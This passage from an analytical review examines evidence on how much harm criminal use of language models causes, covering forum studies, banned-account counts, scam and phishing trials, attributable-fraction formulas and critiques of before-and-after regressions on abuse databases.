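Forum posts can show what offenders do with a model and whether they find it useful. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had identified. The other 2,603 were threads that an open-weight language model had labelled as related to AI-assisted coding.

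They found little sign that chatbots had turned novices into capable hackers. Novices already had ready-made scripts, which were easier to use than code they would have to prompt for and then fix. Experienced programmers saved time, mainly on ordinary tasks such as debugging, and often in their legitimate jobs. Few buyers of chatbots sold specifically for crime described doing anything useful with them, despite much excitement about these products. People who said they had developed one admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Models were more useful to offenders in activities that were already highly automated, including spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

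Hughes and colleagues infer small gains largely from the lack of posts about large ones. They acknowledge that successful criminals have good reason to keep their methods secret, but reply that these forums have always had a lively trade in tools and tutorials, so a method that really worked should have left more evidence. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the same search found detailed advice on using chatbots to fill spam websites. It is much less persuasive for a method that only a few people know and that would lose its value if they shared it.

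The original sample ends before the models of 2026. Hughes and colleagues later extended it to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 closely. By then, coding assistants had become normal on the less technical forums, though members of the more technical ones still argued about them. The newer reading is weaker evidence about the underground as a whole, because up to 548 of the 575 threads were chosen using a language model's labels. In the earlier sample, the researchers had found that threads chosen this way would, on their own, have badly misrepresented what forum members were doing. The data also don't cover models released since July.

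A larger gap is that the study covers only forums anyone can join, not invitation-only groups, organized crime syndicates or states. A government hacking unit has colleagues to ask and secrets to protect, so it has little reason to seek advice from strangers. A scam compound trains its own workers, so the forums would show almost none of their chatbot use. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance scam operations, most of them survivors of trafficking. From late 2024, the interviewers also asked about AI, and all 34 people they spoke to from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the chatbot translate a draft or rewrite it in the tone of a wealthy professional. Managers handed out prompts that had worked.

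The 34 interviewees are not a random sample either. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and several may have worked for the same employers. But since all 34 reported model use, it is probably very common in the compounds they came from.

### Accounts that a company banned

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3 percent) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, or moving deeper into a network after breaking in. The share of accounts Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

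Like any count of banned accounts, this one leaves out misuse that the company did not detect. The 832 are also only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned in this period, chosen because their records contained enough detail to analyse. Both omissions can distort the mix of offences as well as the total. Suppose that 500 accounts write malware and 500 write scam messages, and that a company detects and bans 40 percent of the malware accounts and 10 percent of the scam accounts. Malware will account for 200 of the 250 bans, or 80 percent, even though it is only half of the misuse.

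Detection rates can differ even more than that. Gressel and colleagues tested content filters on invented conversations, 250 of each type. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scams and 75.6 percent of the e-commerce scams. Because romance scams are mostly friendly conversation, it flagged only 2 percent of them, all for the wrong reasons. Companies that ban accounts also have other evidence, including payment details and links between accounts. But a company that relied on a filter like this one would report plenty of tax fraud and almost no romance fraud, even if both were equally common among its users.

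The rise in risk ratings has the same weakness. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic suggests, or its investigators may have become better at finding complex operations. The requirement for detail could also favour long, elaborate attacks over brief ones. Anthropic argues that AI now carries out difficult techniques for people who lack the skill, noting that the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This seems to contradict what Hughes and colleagues found about novices, but the number of techniques an attacker tries with a model doesn't show how many worked, or how many the same person would have tried without it. Most novices may also gain little while a few gain a lot, and Anthropic would be more likely to notice those few.

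### How much a model improves an attempt

How often offenders use models describes only the world with access, which the opening section calls Y(1). If a model only corrects the spelling in emails that would have worked anyway, offenders could use it for 100 percent of their emails without adding any victims.

The missing quantity is the relative risk, which is the success rate of attempts made with a model divided by the success rate of attempts made without one. Comparing offenders who use models with those who don't would not estimate it reliably, because the two groups probably differ in skill, money and choice of victims. In a trial, by contrast, researchers can control who or what contacts each person.

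Gressel and colleagues ran such a trial of romance scams. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, telling them the study was about how people form relationships online. The 22 who finished each chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a member of university staff with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that split up its messages, added typing errors and waited before replying. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a program. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46 percent did so for the program and 18 percent for the human, a relative risk of about 2.6.

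Those percentages mean that roughly ten of the 22 volunteers obeyed the bot and four obeyed the human. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.9 to 6.8, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. The answers are not independent, because each volunteer met both partners. An exact test that allows for this would reach the usual 5 percent threshold only if all four volunteers who obeyed the human had also obeyed the bot. The evidence that volunteers trusted the bot more is stronger (p = 0.007).

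The design may also have exaggerated the difference. The human recommended a puzzle app and the bot a productivity app, each with its own pretext, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. The human and the bot also competed for each volunteer's time. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the bot, and the human might have done better without that competition.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger trial. It sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of the university's security training. When information about an employee was available online, open-weight models searched through it, built a profile and wrote a personalized email. A senior researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, spending seven minutes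 on each. Other employees received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Written by | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | Model | 10.0% |
| Personalized | Human | 24.2% |
| Generic | Model | 3.7% |
| Generic | Human | 4.1% |

The relative risk depends on which emails we compare. A model's personalized email did 2.4 times as well as a human's generic one, but only 0.4 times as well as a human's personalized one. A model's generic email did 0.9 times as well as a human's generic one. That last comparison involves two messages, a password reset written by a person and a survey invitation written by a model, so the topic could matter as much as the author.

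Czybik and colleagues emphasize that personalization by a model almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. Some of that gap arises because most recipients of generic emails had no information about them online, while everyone who got a personalized email did. Among employees with such information, the model's generic email drew clicks from 5.6 to 7.6 percent, depending on how much was available. Compared with that group, personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5, though the group contained only about 300 people.

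### From use to attributable harm

The attributable fraction is the share of all harm that would not have occurred without model use. We can calculate it from a relative risk and the share of cases that involved a model, but the formula depends on whether those cases are attempts or successful crimes.

Take attempts first. Suppose that offenders make N attempts, that they use a model in a share p of these, and that an attempt without a model succeeds with probability s. An attempt with a model succeeds with probability s × RR, where RR is the relative risk. The number of successful crimes is

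N × p × s × RR + N × (1 − p) × s = N × s × [1 + p(RR − 1)].

Without models, the same N attempts would have produced N × s crimes. The difference is N × s × p(RR − 1), and dividing it by the actual number of crimes gives

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)], when p is the share of attempts.

For example, p could be 0.14, the share of business email compromise messages that models wrote, and RR could be 46/18. Out of 10,000 attempts, the 1,400 made with a model would then succeed 46 percent of the time and yield 644 victims. The other 8,600 would succeed 18 percent of the time and yield 1,548. Without models, there would have been 1,800 victims, so models account for 392 of the 2,192 victims, or about 18 percent.

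Now suppose that p is the share of successful crimes that involved a model, as it would be if it came from victims' complaints. Out of C crimes, pC involved a model. Only pC/RR of those would have succeeded without it, and the remaining pC(1 − 1/RR) depended on it. Dividing by C gives

attributable fraction = p(1 − 1/RR), when p is the share of successful crimes.

With the same two inputs, the answer is 0.14 × (1 − 18/46), or about 8.5 percent. This is less than half the other figure because 14 percent of successful crimes means much less model use than 14 percent of attempts. Attempts with a model succeed more often, so if they are 14 percent of attempts, they make up 29 percent of successes (644 of 2,192). Putting 0.29 into the formula for successful crimes gives 18 percent again. The two formulas agree when each uses the right share, but a researcher who confuses the shares can be wrong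 by a factor of two.

Both results are only illustrations, because the inputs come from different offences. The 14 percent comes from emails asking companies for payments, and the 46/18 comes from a week of friendly chat that ended with a harmless app. The uncertainty in the trial alone makes the result useless for policy, because over the interval from 0.9 to 6.8 the attempts formula gives anything from −1 to 45 percent.

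The measurements of use also differ in which formula they fit. The figures from Hao and colleagues are shares of attempts, since they count messages that criminals sent. The FBI's AI label gives a share of reported crimes, most of which succeeded. Anthropic's 67.3 percent fits neither formula because all 832 accounts used a model. It describes how model users divide their time among tasks, and it puts almost no limit on what share of people who write malware use models.

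The table below applies the attempts formula to several values. The top row uses the business email compromise estimate and the middle row uses the spam estimate. The bottom row shows the result if every attempt involves a model, as the interviews suggest is the case at some scam compounds.

| Share of attempts with a model | RR = 1 | RR = 1.2 | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2.6 (46/18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
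| 14% | 0% | 3% | 7% | 18% |
| 51% | 0% | 9% | 20% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 17% | 33% | 61% |

The relative risk matters at least as much as the share of use, and we know far less about it. Hao and colleagues estimated the share from hundreds of thousands of emails, while the ratio in the last column is based on 22 volunteers.

### What carrying a trial into the world assumes

Using a trial's relative risk to estimate real harm assumes that the people in the trial resemble real victims and offenders. Most of the romance scam volunteers had been to university, and they had agreed to talk to their partners every day. Real scammers lose many targets in the first few messages, a stage that the trial skipped. An app also costs nothing, whereas a victim of investment fraud hands over savings. A bot that is 2.6 times as good at getting people to install an app may be more or less than 2.6 times as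 good at getting their money.

The human partners also differed from real offenders. Gressel and colleagues point out that they lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and the desperation of forced labourers. Real scammers would probably have persuaded more than 18 percent, which would shrink the ratio. But the bot used models that newer ones have since replaced, and a current model might persuade more than 46 percent.

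A more basic problem is that the trial compared a program working alone with a person, while workers in the compounds used ChatGPT to polish, translate and draft messages that they then sent themselves. None of the insiders described a scam that ran from start to finish without people, and senior staff still handled the final stage, when the victim pays. For today's compounds, we need the relative risk for a worker with ChatGPT compared with the same worker without it, which neither trial measured.

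The attempts formula also assumes that offenders who use models would otherwise have had the same success rate as other offenders. They might instead be weaker scammers, who would succeed 9 percent of the time without a model, compared with 18 percent for others. The same relative risk would then raise their success rate to 23 percent, and the attributable fraction would fall from 18 to about 10 percent. The formula for successful crimes avoids this problem because it depends only on what would have happened without a model in the crimes that involved one. However, it requires a reliable estimate of the share of successful crimes that involved a model, which victims usually cannot supply.

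Neither formula accounts for a change in the number of attempts, which may be the largest effect. In the Braunschweig trial, the researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 personal emails, which drew 24 clicks. The models' emails had a click rate of only 10 percent, but each took about 45 seconds to write on one graphics processor and cost $0.03. In the same time, the models could have written about 930 emails and drawn about 93 clicks. Comparing success rates alone would miss this increase and lead to the conclusion that switching to a model reduces harm, because the researcher's emails worked 2.4 times as well.

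We can add volume to the attempts formula. If v is the actual number of attempts divided by the number there would have been without models, then

attributable fraction = 1 − 1 / (v × [1 + p(RR − 1)]).

If models increased attempts by 20 percent, so that v = 1.2, the figure for p = 0.14 and RR = 46/18 would rise from 18 to 32 percent. With the same increase in attempts but no change in the success rate, the figure would be 17 percent. Nobody has measured v for any type of fraud. The former scam workers described some pilot schemes in which one person used a model to chat with several victims at once, but said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model. Nor can v be calculated from Hao and colleagues' results, because the share of spam that models write does not show whether the total amount of spam has changed.

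More attempts do not always mean proportionally more victims. People who have lost their savings to one scammer have little left for the next, so scammers who succeed with a model may be taking victims from those without one. In the earlier example, models added 392 victims per 10,000 attempts. If 200 of them would otherwise have lost their money to a different scammer in the same period, there would be 1,992 victims instead of 2,192, and the attributable fraction would drop from 18 to about 10 percent. Trials do not capture this effect because they measure successes per attempt, not the effect on other scammers' attempts. Hughes and colleagues found forum posts in which scammers complained of something similar. Some said that lonely people now turned to chatbots for romance, which left fewer potential victims, and that those who remained had grown suspicious of anything that seemed automated.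 These complaints came from people whose business was going badly, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is.

Defenders respond too. The Braunschweig team had the university exempt its emails from the spam filter, and it warned staff a week before the emails arrived. The exemption probably made little difference at the time, since the university's commercial defences flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails in a separate check. But Czybik and colleagues noted that the sender names would have revealed the campaign once somebody recognized the pattern, and a two-week trial gives defenders little chance to learn. The warning probably lowered the click rates, though nobody knows whether it lowered them equally for all four types of email. If it did not, it also changed the relative risk.

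We can account for filters by multiplying the relative risk by the chance that a model-written message gets through, divided by the chance that a human-written one does. If filters let through 40 percent of model-written messages and 50 percent of human-written ones, the relative risk falls from 2.6 to about 2.0, and the attributable fraction from 18 to 13 percent. The adjustment could equally raise the relative risk. Barracuda thinks that fewer errors and a more formal style probably help malicious emails evade detection. If so, a trial that skips the filter would understate what the model adds.

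## Before-and-after comparisons around the release of ChatGPT

Researchers can check whether the recorded total of some harm changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, without estimating use, success rates and volume separately. They still need a counterfactual, which is what the total would have been in 2023 without ChatGPT.

Comparing the average before the release with the average after it would be a poor guide, because a crime that was already growing would look as if the chatbot had increased it. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend past the event and measures how far the later counts depart from it:

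Y = β0 + β1·time + β2·after + β3·time since + error.

Y is the count in a given week. "Time" numbers the weeks from the start of the data, "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "time since" counts the weeks since the event. β0 is the level at the start, β1 is the weekly trend before the event, β2 is the jump at the event, and β3 is the change in the weekly trend after the event.

Suppose a country records 1,000 frauds a week, and the count grows by 5 each week, reaching 1,250 after 50 weeks. A chatbot then comes out, the count jumps to 1,400, and from then on it grows by 8 each week. β2, the immediate jump, is 150, and β3, the change in weekly growth, is 3. Twenty weeks later the count is 1,560, while the old trend would have reached 1,350, so the estimated effect in that week is 150 + 3 × 20 = 210 frauds.

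The extended trend, β0 + β1·time, stands in for the missing Y(0). The estimate is right only if harm would have followed that trend without the chatbot.

### Two databases and a jump in each

In *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, Luu and Samuel (2025) applied this method to two public databases. The first was AbuseIPDB, where website managers and their security software report internet addresses for abuse ranging from web scraping to phishing and denial-of-service attacks. The site publishes only the latest 30 days of reports, so the researchers rebuilt the series from archived copies and obtained 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. The second was Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams. It supplied 281,115 reports from January 2021 to October 2023.

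| Weekly reports | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the release (β1) | +14,110 a week | +4.2 a week |
| Jump at the release (β2) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Standard error of the jump | 249,000 | 155 |
| Change in trend afterwards (β3) | −16,670 a week (p = 0.079) | +10.2 a week (p = 0.044) |

Both jumps are large. By the end of November 2022, the fitted trend for AbuseIPDB had reached about 4.6 million reports a week, so the jump is about a quarter of that level. The trend for Chainabuse had reached about 950 reports a week, and the jump is about three quarters of that.

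Luu and Samuel attribute the jumps to chatbots giving criminals new possibilities, such as quick phishing text and easy code, and amplifying intentions they already had. They suggest that AbuseIPDB's later decline came from greater public awareness and better security software, and call it trivial compared with the jump. But the decline is weekly, so it accumulates. After 47 weeks, it would shrink the gap between the count and the extended trend from 1.12 million to about 330,000. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that most of the apparent effect had disappeared by October 2023.

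They state their hypothesis as an association and warn that before-and-after data may leave out other causes. But they also call the result evidence of AI's role in cybercrime and use it to argue for new regulation, which is justified only if the association is causal.

### What else could have moved the counts

ChatGPT reached most of the world on the same day, so the study has no group that went without it. The regression's estimate of ChatGPT's effect therefore includes every lasting change that happened around the end of November 2022. Luu and Samuel note that a control series would strengthen their design, but they do not add one.

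FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on November 11, less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Many customers lost access to their money, and fraudsters target people in that position by promising to recover it. Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds*, found that such recovery scams had the highest median loss of any type of cryptocurrency scam in the US and Canadian complaints they classified. The collapse may also have made people readier to report scams in general, or it could have reduced reports by scaring off new investors. Luu and Samuel control for the price of Bitcoin but do not mention FTX, and the price doesn't measure how many customers lost access to their money.

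One known event would have lowered the AbuseIPDB count. On December 14, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the FBI seized the websites of 48 services that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this cut such attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. Some confounders therefore make ChatGPT's effect look smaller, and the total doesn't show whether they outweighed those that make it look larger.

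Part of the jump may also be seasonal. AbuseIPDB's "before" period covers only January to November 2022, and the regression has no terms for the time of year. Denial-of-service attacks usually rise over the Christmas holidays, so a normal December increase would appear as part of the jump. The season alone can't explain why reports stayed high through 2023.

The rate at which incidents are reported to the databases may also have changed. AbuseIPDB accepts automatic reports from security systems, so one large company that connects its servers can add a great many reports even if crime hasn't changed.

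Chainabuse's own growth could produce much of the jump in its reports. According to TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022), the site opened to the public on May 18, 2022, with "hundreds of reports". The study's series starts more than 16 months earlier, and its fitted line implies roughly 49,000 reports before the launch. Nearly all of these must have entered the database later, either as imports from elsewhere or as late reports dated to the original scam. The public could use the site for only about 28 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release, and a new site normally gains users quickly.

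An older site, BitcoinAbuse, is one possible source of imports. Gomez and colleagues report that it began redirecting users to Chainabuse in early June 2023, and TRM Labs (2023) announced that October that it had bought the site and merged its past reports into Chainabuse. The redirection came too late to cause a jump in November 2022, but it could explain the steeper trend afterwards.

The BitcoinAbuse data fit poorly with the causal reading. The yearly totals that Gomez and colleagues give imply about 1,280 reports a week in 2022 and only about 630 a week in the first five months of 2023, so reports on BitcoinAbuse roughly halved while those on Chainabuse nearly doubled. If victims were moving from the old site to the new one, part of the increase on Chainabuse comes from that move rather than from more scams. BitcoinAbuse reports had also fallen by about half between 2020 and 2021, before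 ChatGPT's release, which suggests that such counts can change this much for other reasons.

The published coefficients of the Chainabuse regression also don't match the 281,115 reports that Luu and Samuel say they analysed. In an ordinary least-squares regression with a constant, the fitted values add up to the same total as the data, but here they add up to only about 163,000. Luu and Samuel do not explain the difference of about 118,000 reports. They may have removed duplicates or spam, but a reader can't check how that affected the jump.

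### An immediate jump from gradual adoption

A jump on the day of release would require offenders to adopt ChatGPT at once and use it enough to raise all reported malicious traffic by a quarter. The evidence on use suggests slower adoption. Hao and colleagues' detectors showed a steady rise in model-written emails after the release. In the archive of criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues searched, discussion shifted after ChatGPT's release and again around the arrival of Llama, Bard and Claude 2, which came out between February and July 2023. The topics that changed were fairly harmless, such as reviews of chatbots' quality and ways to automate article writing.

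β2 can reflect a gradual change in harm as well as a sudden one. If harm rose over a few months after the release and then levelled off, a straight line fitted to the post-release weeks would start above the actual level of harm at the release, and part of the gradual rise would appear in β2 as a jump. But β2 can also include changes that happened before the release.

If weekly reports to AbuseIPDB had been flat except for one permanent rise of 1.55 million, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, the regression would have produced coefficients close to the published ones. It would have fitted a single sloping line to the weeks before the release, including the four high ones, and estimated an earlier trend of about +15,000 a week, a jump of about 1.06 million at the release, and a change in trend of about −15,000 a week. The published figures are 14,110, 1.12 million and −16,670. I know of no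 evidence for such a rise, but the coefficients alone cannot rule it out.

### Serial correlation and a missing minus sign

The standard errors in the table are calculated as if each week's departure from the line were independent of the last. This is rarely true of crime data, since a network of infected machines that attacks in one week will probably attack in the next. This kind of dependence, called serial correlation, makes ordinary standard errors too small. The correlation between neighbouring weeks is roughly 0.6 here, so 95 weeks of data estimate an average about as precisely as 24 independent weeks would.

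Luu and Samuel dealt with this in a robustness check, using a model in which each week's error depends partly on the previous one. For AbuseIPDB, the jump stays at 1.12 million and its standard error rises from 249,000 to 307,000. For Chainabuse, where the check also includes the price of Bitcoin, the jump is 700 extra reports a week (95 percent confidence interval 58 to 1,342), and the standard error more than doubles, from 155 to 328. Both jumps remain statistically significant, though the Chainabuse one only narrowly (p = 0.033).

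Once the errors are corrected, the change in trend at Chainabuse is not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.26), and neither is the change at AbuseIPDB. The discussion nevertheless presents a "sustained increase" in cryptocurrency scams as a finding and contrasts it with the fading effect at AbuseIPDB, when there may be no contrast to explain.

Another way to correct the errors is to use *Newey–West* standard errors, which leave the estimate alone and widen its interval to allow for correlation over a chosen number of periods. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) used them with a seven-day window to study a campaign of warnings to people searching the dark web for child sexual abuse material. It found no clear jump at the start of the campaign in how often searches triggered a warning.

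The researchers also ran an augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether shocks to a series fade or accumulate. If they accumulate, the series can drift far from its old trend by chance, and a regression will often find jumps that mean nothing. At the usual significance threshold, the test indicates that shocks fade only if its statistic is below about −2.9. The statistic for AbuseIPDB is −4.968. For Chainabuse, the researchers report 14.531, without a minus sign, and call it strong evidence that the series is stable, but a positive value that large would indicate the opposite.

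A typing error is the most likely explanation, since the paper also gives a p-value below 0.001. Even −14.5 would be surprising for about 145 weekly counts with this much serial correlation. A value around −5 or −6 would be more normal, so the test may have used daily counts instead. This doesn't overturn the result, but the published test isn't reliable evidence about the second series.

None of these corrections addresses the main weakness, which is that the trend from before the release might not have continued even without ChatGPT. Standard errors measure only the noise around the trend line.

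### Tests that would help

An easy test is to rerun the regression using only data from before ChatGPT's release, with a false release date in each of many weeks, and see how large the jumps are. If jumps of 25% are common, the one in November 2022 is not unusual.

*Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?* (2025) used an interrupted time series to look for changes in 175 features of headlines after the release of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. It also tested the release dates of earlier models, and found significant lasting changes in several features after GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and even Gopher, a DeepMind model that, as far as the study could establish, never had a public website. Gopher can't have changed how journalists write if they couldn't use it. Some of these results are probably chance, because 175 tests at the 5 percent level would produce about nine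 false positives on average if nothing had changed. News style also drifts all the time, and the method will attribute that drift to whatever date is tested.

A useful test for Chainabuse would be to run the regression with May 18, 2022 as a false release date for ChatGPT, because a jump there would show that the regression picks up changes in the website. AbuseIPDB is harder to test this way because it has only 48 weeks of data before ChatGPT's release, so a false date in the middle would leave 24 weeks on each side.

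A control series, like the stolen cheques in the earlier discussion of reporting rates, would help account for events that affect the whole database. For AbuseIPDB, this could be a category of attack that was already automated with old software and that a chatbot could do little to increase.

A researcher could also let the effect start later or build up slowly. If chatbots drive the increase, harm should follow offenders' measured use of them, such as the share of malicious emails that detectors flag as AI-written, and the model should fit better when that share replaces the simple before-and-after variable. The researcher has to choose the timing and shape of the effect in advance, because trying twenty start dates and reporting the best one would produce a statistically significant jump in many series where no real jump occurred.

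### The jump that did not appear in phishing

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, use the same date but reach nearly the opposite view. They argue that if chatbots were fuelling phishing, one would naively expect a large increase in reported attacks after November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that collects phishing reports, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a company that gave away internet domain names. The group's counts then stayed roughly stable.

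If losing Freenom's free web addresses cut phishing sharply, then the supply of addresses probably limited phishers more than writing emails did, and a tool that makes writing easier would add little. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case fluent prose would be of no use to them.

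This evidence counts against Luu and Samuel, whose explanation relies heavily on phishing. If ChatGPT had increased malicious activity by a quarter within weeks, phishing should have been among the first crimes to increase.

A flat series, though, is weak evidence that chatbots had no effect, because it lacks a counterfactual just as a jump does. If better filters and the loss of Freenom would have cut phishing by 10 percent, and chatbots raised it by 11 percent from that lower level, the count would barely change. Lower reporting rates, larger losses per victim or a move from phishing into investment fraud could also hide an effect.

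The effect may also have been too small to see. Suppose offenders used models in 5 percent of phishing attempts in 2023, and those attempts succeeded 1.5 times as often as the rest. The attempts formula from the previous section gives an attributable fraction of about 2.4 percent, which no one could detect in an annual total. If reporting held steady, the series can rule out a sudden, very large effect. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology, in which case the increase would come after their data end.

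### Police action against sellers of attacks

The method works better when the event is sudden, its effect should be immediate and it happens more than once. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied whether police reduced denial-of-service attacks by arresting the operators of "booters", seizing their sites and warning their customers. Booters are websites that sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. When the FBI seizes a booter, its customers can't order attacks from it that evening, so an immediate drop in attacks is plausible, unlike an immediate jump in harm after ChatGPT's release.

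The study counted attacks with sensors that pose as the badly configured machines booters exploit, so the data did not depend on victims' reports. Its model covered June 2016 to April 2019 and included a trend, seasonal terms and a separate term for Easter, because attacks rise in the school holidays. The model's coefficients represent proportional changes, so the coefficient of −0.393 for the FBI's operation of December 2018 means there were 32 percent fewer attacks than expected (e^−0.393 is about 0.68).

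| Event | All countries | How long | United States | France | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks | −30% | −52% | −35% |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks | −4% (n.s.) | −30% | −24% |
| Police close the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks | −24% | −22% | +146% |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks | −31% | −9% (n.s.) | −19% (n.s.) |
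| FBI arrests and seizures, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks | −49% | −1% (n.s.) | −16% |

(Entries marked n.s. are not statistically significant.)

Collier and colleagues arrived at these five dates by looking for periods in which attacks fell well below the model's predictions, adding a term for each, and then finding that the periods matched known events. This makes the p-values too small, since a period chosen because it is low will naturally test as low. Some matches could also be coincidental, because their timeline lists a dozen dated events within the model's span. By my count, a random drop would have about a one in six chance of starting within two weeks after one of them, so one match would prove little, but five out of five would be very unlikely by chance.

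A second source supports the result. Many booters display a running total of the attacks they have carried out, and these totals grew more slowly at the same times, and for similar periods, as the sensors' counts fell. The two datasets have different flaws, so one change in measurement is unlikely to explain both declines.

The evidence is weakest for December. The model covers only three Decembers, all with a police or court event, which leaves little information about a normal Christmas. The drops also show only that attacks fell after the events. The researchers found no consistent effect across the many court cases that received publicity.

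Four years later, the police tried the method again, with one wave of seizures in December 2022 and a second in May 2023. Vu and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, evaluated both waves. The first had the short-lived effect described above, and the second had almost none. Over half the sites seized in the first wave came back, within a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors.

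Differences between countries give further clues about cause. Attacks on France hardly changed after the FBI's operation, and Collier and colleagues suggest that this is because France has its own French-language booters. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after Webstresser was closed, and they interpret the increase as revenge on the Dutch police, who led the closure. They proposed these explanations after seeing the results, so the explanations are less convincing than predictions would have been.

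The clearest comparison comes from an advertising campaign that ran only in Britain. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. During 2017, attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States, with slopes of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively on a common index. While the adverts ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1. A British court had sentenced a man over the booter vDOS only days before the adverts began, but the sentencing's measured effect in the UK lasted three weeks, while British attacks stayed flat for months. Without the American data, a researcher could not have known whether growth had stopped only in Britain or everywhere.

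## Comparing groups with different exposure: difference-in-differences

The comparison of British and American attacks during the advertising campaign is a simple difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group whose exposure changed and subtracts the change in a comparison group over the same period. A search in December 2026 found no study applying the method to criminal use of language models. Economists have used it to study fraud and other crime after earlier changes in technology, and their work shows what problems a study of language models would probably face.

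### Two groups and two periods

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in one region but not in its neighbour, and fraud victims in both regions report to the same agency.

| Fraud reports | Before | After | Change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region where access arrived | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 | 1.30 |
| Region where it did not | 800 | 960 | +160 | 1.20 |

Subtracting the changes gives 300 − 160 = 140 extra reports. By this method, the region with access would have had 1,160 reports without the chatbot, so the chatbot raised reports by 12 percent. We could instead assume that reports there would have grown by 20 percent, as they did in the comparison region, reaching 1,200. The effect is then 100 reports, or 1.30/1.20 − 1 = 8.3 percent.

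Both calculations assume parallel trends, meaning that the two regions would have changed alike had access not changed. The subtraction assumes that both would have gained the same number of reports, and the ratio assumes that both would have grown by the same percentage. The two assumptions cannot both hold here, because the neighbour's increase of 160 reports is 20 percent of its initial 800 but only 16 percent of the 1,000 in the region with access. The choice between them can reverse the sign of the estimate. If reports in the region with access had risen to only 1,180, the subtraction would estimate that access added 20 reports, while the ratio would estimate that it reduced reports by 1.7 percent.

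A researcher therefore has to choose a scale and justify it, preferably before seeing the results. Percentages usually make more sense for recorded fraud, because population growth and internet use tend to multiply the count, and a constant difference in reporting rates cancels out in a ratio. Levels would make more sense if the main change was a new gang that sent the same number of messages to each region.

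### The regression and the event study

With many groups and periods, researchers usually estimate a regression such as

ln Y = α(group) + γ(period) + δ·D + error.

Y is the count in one group in one period. Each group has its own α, which captures its permanent differences from other groups, and each period has its own γ, which captures changes common to all groups. D is 1 for groups that have access in that period and 0 otherwise. In the example, δ is ln 1.30 − ln 1.20 = 0.080, and e^0.080 is 1.083, the same 8.3 percent increase. With Y in place of ln Y, δ is 140. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers who count rare events in small areas often use a Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count instead.

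D can also measure how strongly a change affected each group. In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by March 2022 only 17 percent of users had agreed. The rule did not cover Android phones. Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, reasoned that fraudsters would have less fresh personal data to exploit, especially where many people owned iPhones. They estimated the iPhone share in each US zip code from phone location data, and used monthly complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, from January 2019 to June 2022. Their strictest version gives each county its own γ for every month, so it compares zip codes in the same county at the same time. They found that a 10-percentage-point higher iPhone share was associated with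 6.1 percent fewer complaints after Apple's change.

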